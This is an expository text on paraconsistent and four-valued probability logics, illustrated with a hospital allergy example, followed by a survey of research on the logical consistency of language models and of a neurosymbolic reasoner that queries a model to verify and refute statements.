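Hyperon, the newer version of OpenCog, keeps its knowledge in a shared store called the Atomspace. *Paraconsistent Interzones*, an undated blog post by Goertzel, describes subsystems for logic, procedure learning and pattern recognition, each of which may develop its own axioms. Keeping the subsystems consistent with one another would take too much computation, so Goertzel wants the Atomspace to tolerate contradictions between them.

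Goertzel does not want contradictions everywhere, because consistency saves effort. An agent that settles 1,000 yes-or-no questions can ignore all but one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of answers. He therefore suggests ordinary probabilities for whatever the system is attending to, and contradiction-tolerant ones for material at the edge of its attention. Cyc similarly keeps each context consistent while allowing inconsistency across the whole, but Goertzel wants the conflicting parts to interact. The hard question is how far a contradiction may spread when they do, and he leaves a rigorous treatment for elsewhere.

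Goertzel's 2021 paper supplies the numbers, starting from a logic by the computer scientist Anna Patterson that has the same four pairs of marks as Belnap's. Goertzel calls each pair a p-bit, short for "paraconsistent bit", and gets from p-bits to PLN in three steps.

1. Divide the agent's experience into N small situations, each with at most one observation for the statement and at most one against it. Each situation then has a p-bit.
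2. Average the p-bits, which gives the pair (n⁺/N, n⁻/N).
3. Multiply by N to recover the counts n⁺ and n⁻, and calculate the strength and confidence from them.

Suppose the patient's chart has ten entries, of which three report the allergy, one denies it and six don't mention it. The average is (0.3, 0.1), the counts are 3 and 1, and the strength is 0.75.

Some of the situations can be hypothetical. The agent can generate these by leaving out random parts of its memory, rearranging events, or supposing that one of its beliefs is false and working out what it would then have observed. The result will depend on which of these methods it uses and how often.

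The calculation relating averaged p-bits to evidence counts is correct but very simple. It covers only PLN's simplest values and does not derive the deduction rule. Goertzel expects the method to extend to PLN's more complex values, which describe whole probability distributions, but he does not work this out. He also sketches a programming language in which each program carries one record of steps towards proving a claim and another of steps towards refuting it, but says he has not tried to complete the formal details. In December 2024, he described the work of connecting PLN with paraconsistent logic in Hyperon as still in progress.

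The paper gives two rules for negation, and the second needs correcting. The first swaps the two numbers, while the second subtracts each from 1. They agree on True and False, but the second turns Both into Neither. Applied to (0.3, 0.1), swapping correctly gives (0.1, 0.3), while subtracting gives (0.7, 0.9), which would mean that there is abundant evidence both for and against the denial of an allergy.

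Averaging also loses information about conflict. Suppose a second chart has two entries that only report the allergy, one that both reports and denies it, and seven that don't mention it. The average is again (0.3, 0.1), although this chart has an entry that contradicts itself and the first has none. The agent needs a third number to tell the two charts apart.

### Four-part probabilities

*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) keeps that third number. In each state of its models, every atom has one of Belnap's four values, and an ordinary probability function gives weights to the states. For any sentence, the total weight divides into four parts: belief (evidence for it only), disbelief (evidence against it only), conflict (both) and ignorance (neither).

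Suppose a patient's old file is in an archive, and the hospital agent has not seen it. The agent gives a weight of 0.5 to the file containing only reports of an allergy, 0.1 to its containing only denials, 0.2 to its containing both and 0.2 to its containing neither. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the states with evidence for it, so

- p(allergic) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
- p(not allergic) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3
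- p(allergic and not allergic) = 0.2.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents the first two numbers as a point in a square whose corners are Belnap's values, which gives a continuous version of his diagram. The agent here is at (0.7, 0.3), but an ordinary agent with a credence of 0.7 would be at the same point. Only the 0.2 for the contradiction shows that the first agent expects some conflict.

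These probabilities obey three axioms: p(A) is between 0 and 1, p(A) is at most p(B) if A entails B, and p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B). The last two are also among Paris's axioms for logics such as LP.

In the example, the third axiom gives "allergic or not allergic" a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the missing 0.2 represents ignorance. The axioms are so weak that an agent can satisfy them all by giving every sentence a probability of 0.5. They still require a lot of computation, because the second requires the agent to respect every entailment in the logic, and deciding whether one sentence entails another is coNP-complete.

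An earlier system by Michael Dunn calculated the four parts of "A and B" directly from those of A and B, multiplying the two beliefs. Klein and colleagues object that this makes all statements independent, so evidence about one statement could never affect belief in another. The rule would also turn a belief of 0.5 in A into a belief of 0.25 in "A and A".

### Learning and combining reports

To learn that there is evidence for A, the agent conditionalises on A as usual, dividing p(B and A) by p(A).

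Learning that there is *no* evidence for A needs a separate rule, because that is different from finding evidence against A:

new p(B) = (p(B) − p(B and A)) / (1 − p(A)).

In the archive example, the results are as follows.

| What the agent learns about the file | p(allergic) | p(not allergic) |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a report of an allergy | 1 | 0.29 |
| It contains no report of an allergy | 0 | 0.33 |
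| It contains a report of an allergy and no denial | 1 | 0 |
| It contains a report and a denial | 1 | 1 |

The first row differs most from ordinary probability. The agent is certain of "allergic" but still gives "not allergic" a probability of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, because the file may also contain a denial. The last two rows each combine two simple updates, and Klein and colleagues prove that the order of the updates does not matter.

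They also adapt Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If new evidence raises p(allergic) from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent multiplies the weight of every state with evidence for the allergy by 0.9 / 0.7 and the weight of every other state by 0.1 / 0.3. The probability of "not allergic" falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, whereas an agent using ordinary probability would have to lower it to 0.1. As with the original rule, the order of two such changes can affect the result.

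The separate numbers also allow new ways to combine sources. For example, one doctor might have ordinary credences of 0.8 in "allergic" and 0.2 in "not allergic", while another has the reverse.

| Method | Allergic | Not allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credulous: take the higher number for each | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cautious: take the lower number for each | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pessimist: lower for the statement, higher for its negation | 0.2 | 0.8 |

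The credulous method yields a conflict of 0.6, and the cautious method yields an ignorance of 0.6. The pessimist method suits claims that are dangerous to accept if they are false, and Klein and colleagues suggest it for the claim that a new drug is safe. Applied to "she is allergic", it would lean towards rejecting the claim, whereas the hospital wants to lean towards accepting it.

All but the average are flawed here because they depend only on the highest and lowest numbers, so three reports against one count the same as one against one. The agent also can't take the higher number for every sentence. If one doctor is certain of the allergy and the other is certain there is none, both give the contradiction a probability of 0. Taking the higher numbers would make "allergic" and "not allergic" both 1 and the contradiction 0, and the third axiom would then require "allergic or not allergic"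 to have a probability of 2.

It is also unclear which situations the weights should describe. They could describe a random draw from the hospital's four reports, for example, or what an unseen file might contain.

| Reports in each sample | Belief | Disbelief | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the belief and conflict figures reflect only the three-to-one majority when each sample contains one report, and only the conflict when it contains all four. An agent therefore needs to know the sample size to interpret these figures.

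### Marking some evidence as reliable

In August 2026, Borja Macías and colleagues extended this system with the operator ∘, which marks information as reliable. Belief and disbelief each divide into a reliable and an ordinary part, so with conflict and ignorance there are six parts. Conflict and ignorance do not divide, because reliable information about a statement must favour exactly one side.

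The archived file might contain the result of an allergist's test, which the hospital treats as final. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 belief is reliable and 0.2 is not, and the disbelief of 0.1 is split equally. The probability that the information about the allergy is reliable is then 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. If the agent learns only that the file contains a final result, and divides by 0.35 as in the simple update, "allergic" rises to about 0.86 and "not allergic" falls to about 0.14. The two now sum to 1, as they would for an ordinary agent.

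A belief marked "reliable" can still be false. Borja Macías and colleagues explain that the word can mean an agent's unwillingness to change its opinion, and their example puts convinced theists and convinced atheists in the two reliable groups, at least one of which is wrong. The mark records which questions the agent considers settled, and a hospital that settled a question too early could not reopen it within the logic.

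The extended logic also contains all of classical logic, because it has a second negation that behaves classically. This makes it more expressive, but its first axiom gives probability 1 to every theorem, so an agent that obeys it has to recognise every classical logical truth. Belnap–Dunn logic at least partly avoided this demand for logical omniscience because it has no logical truths.

### Annotated logic and the Emmy robots

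Robots have used separate degrees of evidence for and against a statement since the late 1990s. Around 1990, Newton da Costa, V. S. Subrahmanian and others developed annotated logics, in which each atom carries a label. In one version, the label is a pair (μ, λ), where μ is the degree of evidence for the atom and λ the degree of evidence against it. Both degrees are between 0 and 1, but they need not add up to 1, and negation swaps them.

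Jair Minoro Abe and João Inácio da Silva Filho, working in São Paulo, used this logic in the controller of a small mobile robot called Emmy, and later versions followed. Ultrasonic sensors supply evidence for and against a statement such as "the way ahead is clear". The controller then calculates two numbers:

- degree of certainty = μ − λ
- degree of contradiction = μ + λ − 1.

Thresholds on these numbers divide the possible readings into twelve regions. Four are close to Belnap's values and eight lie between them. Each region corresponds to a movement, such as going forward or turning. Readings of (0.9, 0.1) give a certainty of 0.8 and a contradiction of 0. Readings of (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) both give a certainty of 0, but the first pair gives a contradiction of 0.6 and the second gives −0.6, which indicates missing evidence.

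Emmy shows that a machine can act on conflicting readings immediately, using a few subtractions and comparisons, without first making them consistent. It is weaker evidence for the logic itself, because the robot chains together almost no inferences, so there was little risk of explosion, and any conventional program could apply the same thresholds to the same two numbers.

The degree of contradiction can also be zero when there is conflict because, in the terms of Klein and colleagues, it equals conflict minus ignorance. For the archived file, the agent gives conflict and ignorance a weight of 0.2 each, so the degree of contradiction is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and a controller like Emmy's would detect no contradiction.

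### Choosing a drug

If the hospital has to treat the patient before anyone can fetch the file, the doctor needs the probability that the patient is allergic. The agent's 0.7 is the probability that the file contains a report of an allergy, and the four-part system doesn't connect the two probabilities.

Past patients could supply the connection. Suppose the following rates hold.

| Contents of the file | Weight | Share of such patients who are allergic |
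|---|---|---|
| Only reports of an allergy | 0.5 | 90% |
| Only denials | 0.1 | 5% |
| Both | 0.2 | 50% |
| Neither | 0.2 | 10% |

The probability of an allergy is then 0.45 + 0.005 + 0.1 + 0.02, or about 0.58. With the harms assumed earlier, X is the better choice on any of these figures. But if giving X wrongly were one and a half times as harmful as giving Y wrongly, X would be better only if the probability of an allergy were above 0.6. An agent that used 0.7 as that probability would then choose X when Y was the better choice.

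This calculation uses only ordinary probability, and the four-part system is also based on it. Klein and colleagues prove that every probability function satisfying their axioms comes from exactly one ordinary probability function over sets of atoms and negated atoms. The two ordinary statements suggested earlier, "some source reports an allergy" and "some source denies one", can therefore replace the atom "she is allergic" without losing information, and they do not contradict each other. The probability of the contradiction becomes the probability that both statements are true, and learning that there is evidence for the allergy becomes ordinary conditionalisation on the first.

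The ordinary version can also include a third statement, that she really is allergic, along with how often each source is wrong and whether one copied another. The decision depends on these. A designer could add similar statements to a four-part model, but would want the statement about the patient herself to behave classically.

The four-part version does not save computation either. With n atoms it has 4ⁿ possible states instead of 2ⁿ, so 20 atoms give about a trillion states instead of about a million. Checking whether a list of four-part probabilities satisfies the axioms is at least as hard as checking ordinary coherence, because ordinary coherence is the special case in which every atom has zero conflict and zero ignorance.

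The four parts are a convenient summary for an agent that has records but no error rates. They separate conflict from ignorance, which the single figure of 0.58 does not, and this helps the agent decide what to find out next. An ordinary probability function over the contents of the file contains the same four numbers, so an agent using that function can also separate conflict from ignorance if it keeps the four numbers after calculating the 0.58.

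## How consistent language models are

Unlike the designs described so far, a large language model has no explicit rules for what follows from its information. Developers train a neural network on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to answer questions. The text is full of contradictions, and this training does not guarantee that the model's answers will agree with one another. Researchers can only check the answers' consistency by questioning the model, and they use four main tests.

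| Test | How a model could fail it in the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Negation | It answers yes to both "Is she allergic?" and "Is she not allergic?" |
| Implication | It accepts that she is allergic and that allergic patients get X, but denies that she gets X |
| Rephrasing | It answers yes to "Is she allergic to penicillin?" and no to "Does she have a penicillin allergy?" |
| Coherence | It gives a probability of 0.7 that she is allergic and 0.5 that she is not |

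A researcher can run all four without knowing whether the patient is allergic, which makes them useful for questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Negation

Older models failed simple tests. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model, answered "true" when asked both whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models, in which larger models were no better, and sometimes worse, at detecting a "not" unless their developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

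Recent models still make a related mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", drawn from a dataset of 105,048 examples. When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open models ranged from 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B).

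These figures do not measure how often a model would affirm both p and not-p. People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated the "not" as a slip. But the more confident models were in their answer to the original question, the more likely they were to repeat it when the question was negated. Someone who used that answer to decide what to exclude would find the negated question easier if they were confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models to find out why. They found that a "not" in the question weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens parts that favour some other city, such as Paris, but the model still answers "Madrid" if the support for it is strong enough.

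The best models do much better when the prompt defines "not" exactly. In logic programming, "not p" usually means that the program cannot prove p, but definitions differ on what follows in some cases. For example, a program with only the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two acceptable sets of conclusions, one containing p and the other q. Under a credulous definition, p follows because it is in one of the sets. Under a sceptical definition, p does not follow because it is missing from the other. A third definition leaves p undefined. *Not What You Meant* (2026) told models which of four definitions to use and compared their answers with a solver's. On the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right every time. Sonnet 5 can therefore follow a precise rule for negation, even though it often gives the same answer when "not" is added to an ordinary question.

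### Implication and fact-checking

In a 2022 test, the question-answering model Macaw agreed that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, looked for similar failures in claims built with "not", "and" and "or". They counted a model as consistent if its verdict on a compound claim followed logically from its verdicts on the parts. For example, a model that accepts "the ward is on the third floor" and "she is allergic" must also accept the two joined by "and". Models including Llama 2 and Gemma 2B were often inconsistent, especially on complex claims. Those models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

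A model can pass this test and still be wrong. If it mistakenly rejects the claim about the floor, it must also reject the compound claim to be consistent.

### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a Dutch book to models that predict events. They treated a model's forecasts as prices and calculated the profit an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits conflicting prices, could make whatever happens. They call what they measure consistency, but it is coherence, because the forecasts are probabilities.

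Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.50 and not-P a probability of 0.60. In the kind of market Paleka and colleagues use, a trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the statement is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. A trader who moves the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 therefore gains about 0.01 whether P is true or false. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts that allows a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for P and 0.01 for not-P add up to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.06.

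They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with ten kinds of check. Most models answered 5,000 sets of related questions, some from prediction markets and others generated from news articles. The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed each of four checks.

| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
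| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rephrasing | Equivalent statements get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional probability | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

The implication check only requires one number to be no larger than another, so a forecaster that picked its numbers at random would pass about half the time. The lower failure rate on this check therefore does not mean that o1-mini was better at implication.

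Less coherent models tended to be less accurate, though the strength of the relationship varied by check. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Across the models, the correlation between total arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The correlation was strongest for the check on conditional probability, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where less coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues accept that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks. A forecaster can also pass the checks on negation and rephrasing by always answering 50%, regardless of the question.

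### Incoherent probability judgements

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found patterns in the models' probability judgments like those in people's. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these is P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The sums were close to zero when they had equal numbers of positive and negative terms, and rose as positive terms outnumbered negative ones. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully so.

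One explanation is that the reasoner has coherent probabilities but estimates them from a few imagined cases and pulls each estimate towards 0.5. Suppose it imagines eight days for each estimate, then adds one day when the event happens and one when it doesn't. If the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for "cold and not rainy" and 0.6 for "rainy or cold", the average estimates are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, so 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 gives 0.10 instead of 0. The formula is the same as NARS's expectation with k = 2. Zhu and Griffiths favour this explanation but admit random noise in the judgements would produce the same pattern.

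Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on questions that depend on something the records do not state. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how many of each source's past reports were correct. The model is asked, in separate conversations, how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close in each case. The correct answers fit together as follows:

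0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful, 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is careful, 0.374 is the probability of closure if it is careless, and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure. For each item, Potash compares the model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers and measures the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

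All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash worded some questions three ways to separate gaps that depend on the wording from gaps that persist across all three.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
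| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The two best models were within about two percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. Most of GLM's gap comes from its sensitivity to wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's judgements conflict regardless of how Potash phrases the question. The persistent gaps are based on only 83 comparisons, and the models ran at different reasoning settings, so the ranking in the table is approximate.

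The models also passed the simplest checks. Their probabilities for a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and the gaps almost vanished when a synthetic item supplied every number. The gaps were largest for claims made up of several linked parts, with evidence in words such as "usually", where they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. We cannot conclude from this that models have steadily improved since o1-mini, because Potash's models worked from records in the prompt, while o1-mini had to forecast real events.

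In all seven models, answers with larger gaps were less accurate. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Part of this link is inevitable, because two figures far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, since a hospital could compute it without knowing the right answer.

Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent, even when different wordings of the same question led the same model to reason for longer. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. A logical inductor becomes more coherent as it computes for longer, but this is a property of its algorithm that language models do not share.

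### Training models to be consistent

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) adds logical constraints to the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. Suppose a model answers "true" to p with probability a, and "true" to not-p with probability b. If we treat the answers as independent, the probability that exactly one is "true" is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of this. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the probability is 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. If training lowers b to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

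But a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 give the same loss of 0.20, so a model could satisfy the constraint by giving the false statement a high probability. Designers therefore combine the constraints with known facts, so that the constraints extend what the model learns from those facts to related statements.

Ghosh and colleagues raised the consistency of their fact-checking models by an average of 14% with fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, so Yoon and colleagues tried to limit the damage with a method that makes larger corrections where the model was more confident of its original answer. The method reduced negation failures and harmed general performance less than standard fine-tuning.

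LawZero, a research organisation, has proposed training a system called Scientist AI to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and penalising it for incoherent probabilities. None of the seven models in Potash's experiment had this training, so the results provide a baseline for the proposal but do not show whether the training would work.

### Choosing a consistent set of answers

Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a program called a weighted MaxSAT solver to overturn those that clash with the rest. The solver looks for a way to make the answers consistent that keeps the total confidence in the overturned answers as low as possible.

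Suppose a model is 95% confident that a magpie is a bird, 90% confident that birds have wings, and 60% confident that a magpie does not have wings. The solver overturns the last answer because doing so carries the smallest penalty, 0.60. If the model had been 97% confident of that answer, the solver would have rejected the claim that birds have wings instead. If the hospital's four reports had equal weights, the solver would choose the same answer as the database repair that deletes the fewest reports, and it would have the same weakness if some reports were copies. Someone also has to supply the constraints, and finding the best set of answers is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability.

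Paleka and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on forecasts. Their program gets the probabilities of P and not-P from GPT-4o mini, finds the coherent prices the arbitrageur would choose, and returns those instead. Repeating the process made the forecasts more coherent on negation, but did not reliably make them more coherent on other checks or more accurate. Each extra round also doubles the number of forecasts the program needs from the model, so four rounds take 16.

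Potash's results suggest that coherence alone brings so little accuracy because a conflict between a model's answers shows that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. For every model, the figure implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in fewer than half of all cases, so replacing direct answers with implied ones would not improve most of them. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the implied figure was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

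### Passing the reasoning to a prover

A language model can also translate a problem into formal logic and have a theorem prover do the inference, or write a formal proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. If the software accepts the argument, the conclusion follows from the formal premises. In 2023, Theo Olausson and colleagues reported that a fairly small open model with a prover scored 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4 without one on one set of logic problems. The gain may be smaller now that the best models solve many such problems without help.

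The weak point is the translation into logic, which can leave out facts that a prover needs. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A prover cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation omits that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Hard problems can also take a solver weeks or months.

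A prover also makes contradictions more dangerous. If a program passes a language model's conflicting answers to a classical prover as premises, the prover can derive any statement from them. The program therefore needs a consistency check or a logic that tolerates contradictions. Some designs ask the model to verify each claim and, separately, to refute it.

The position paper *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that valid reasoning from true premises can still mislead. For example, a prover would accept "one report states that the patient is not allergic to penicillin" because it follows from the hospital's file, but a doctor who read only that statement would probably conclude that penicillin is safe for her.

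### What language models suggest about foundations

Probabilists can point out that language models learn by predicting probabilities. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Over many texts, the model with the lowest average penalty is the one whose probabilities match the real frequencies. This training has produced systems that can answer every question on the main test in *Not What You Meant*.

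A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, but this doesn't guarantee coherent beliefs, because the probabilities are about words. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is she allergic?" and 0.6 after "Is she not allergic?" Each set of probabilities satisfies the axioms of probability, and no axiom connects the two sets, because they are predictions about different texts. They conflict only if we read the answers as claims about whether she is allergic.

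Larger or more accurate models have tended to be more coherent, which is better evidence for the probabilist. Queloz (2025) discusses an explanation from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that truths form a fairly simple web into which falsehoods do not fit. A model that fits the simplest account to inconsistent text might therefore arrive at a mostly consistent picture of the world. But perfectly accurate judgements are automatically coherent, so the correlation may only show that coherence comes with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues increased coherence directly, and this did not reliably improve accuracy.

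Someone who favours tolerating inconsistency can reply that these systems became capable without any guarantee of consistency. Their training text and their answers both contain contradictions, yet a model that contradicts itself about an albatross does not go on to affirm every sentence. This is good evidence against the claim that an agent must be consistent to be useful. It is weaker evidence for paraconsistent logic, because the models were not built to follow such a logic. They avoid explosion as people do, by not drawing every conclusion that classical logic permits. Their success also does not show that the contradictions are beneficial.

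In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that a model should sometimes depart from each one. They would treat consistency as a norm that a model can override if it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear. They criticise benchmarks that count every inconsistency as a fault.

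Many such departures are consistent once the rule includes the reason for them. Suppose a model recommends telling one patient a diagnosis at once and another tomorrow, because the second has asked to wait for her husband. Both recommendations follow a single rule about patients' wishes. Cyc's staff also removed the conflict about seeing noses in the dark by adding the reason to the rule. The proposal is more controversial where stating the reason would not remove the conflict.

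*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example of inconsistency that is harder to defend. When asked for utilitarian answers, a model called equal distribution of a resource a strict obligation in one response, but in another it allowed favouring busy branches at the expense of equal access. Its answers shifted with the benefits each prompt emphasised. By the standard Stenseke and colleagues propose, this would be acceptable only if the model could give a good reason for the change.

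Both sides of the dispute over foundations assume that a model's answers express beliefs, but the answers may not. A belief normally affects many other judgements and stays the same when a question about it is reworded. In Potash's experiment, the answers of several models moved by the equivalent of ten percentage points or more between wordings. If an answer is only a likely continuation of the text, two conflicting answers are no more irrational than two novels with different endings. The persistent gaps are some evidence against this view, because they suggest stable judgements that conflict, although a stable habit of answering could also produce them.

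The objection matters less when a model is part of a larger system. If the hospital's agent stores a model's answer that the patient is not allergic and later uses it as a premise in choosing drug Y, the agent has that belief, whether or not the model does.

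## A four-valued reasoner that consults a language model

Bradley Allen and colleagues combine a language model with a prover for a paraconsistent logic, so the model's conflicting answers do not cause explosion. They published their system in 2025 and extended the paper, *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, in 2026. The system is a working version of Belnap's question-answering computer, with a language model as one of its sources.

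### Two questions about each statement

The prover handles "and", "or", "not" and general rules. When it reaches an atomic statement, such as "valium is a sedative", it queries the language model twice, once to check whether the model can verify the statement and once to check whether the model can refute it.

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
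| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both (a glut) |
| No | No | Neither (a gap) |

In Allen and colleagues' examples, "penguins are birds" is True and "penguins fly" is False. The claim that America was discovered in 1492 is Neither, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

The second question is needed because failing to verify a statement is different from refuting it. Language models can confuse the two. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks a model's encyclopedia articles, explicitly tells its fact-checking model that missing evidence does not refute a claim, because without this rule the model tends to reject claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

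A model may give different answers to the same question, so the system asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. But voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The experiments also used a setting that makes replies less random, so the three replies were probably similar. The system then caches the result and reuses it whenever the statement comes up again.

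If a reply answers neither yes nor no, perhaps because the connection failed, that half of the pair is undefined. The prover uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, in which a compound with an undefined part is itself undefined. So p does not entail "p or q", because q may be undefined. Both steps of Lewis's argument for explosion therefore fail, whereas in FDE only the second does. No reply in the factuality experiment was undefined, so the experiment used only Belnap's four values.

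### What the theorems guarantee

A prover is sound if everything it proves follows in its logic, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. Thomas Ferguson, one of Allen's co-authors, had already developed a sound and complete tableau method for this logic. A tableau breaks statements into their parts along separate branches, and closes any branch that reaches an impossible combination. Allen and colleagues prove that the method remains sound and complete when the atoms' values come from a language model.

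In this logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it holds on every assignment of values that makes the premises hold. The model's cached answers are one such assignment, so whatever follows in the logic also holds there. Someone could also write any other assignment into the cache in advance, and the system would read it without consulting the model. The system could therefore use any possible assignment, so adding the model doesn't change which inferences are valid.

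The proof holds only if the cached values stay fixed. Suppose the model verified "valium is a sedative" the first time it was asked and failed to verify it the second time. The prover might put both results on one branch and close it, even though no single assignment of values produced the clash.

But the theorems do not require the cached values to be correct, and would still hold if someone filled the cache by tossing coins. They guarantee that the logic adds no mistakes of its own, which is useful but much weaker than guaranteeing true conclusions. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and test the model's answers separately.

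### The factuality experiment

In May 2025, Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 items from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. GPQA contains difficult science questions written by experts, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on subjects such as history, art and video games. Each item paired a question with a proposed answer, and half of the proposed answers were correct.

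They used three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout). For comparison, they asked each model a single true-or-false question about each item.

The system gives a verdict when the value is True or False, and abstains when it is Both or Neither. Coverage is the share of items that get a verdict. Macro-F1 measures accuracy by averaging two scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each score combines the share of verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of items of that kind that the system finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect judge 1.

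| Benchmark | Models | Macro-F1 with one question | Macro-F1 with two questions | Coverage with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.56 | 0.61 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.57 | 0.62 | 50% |

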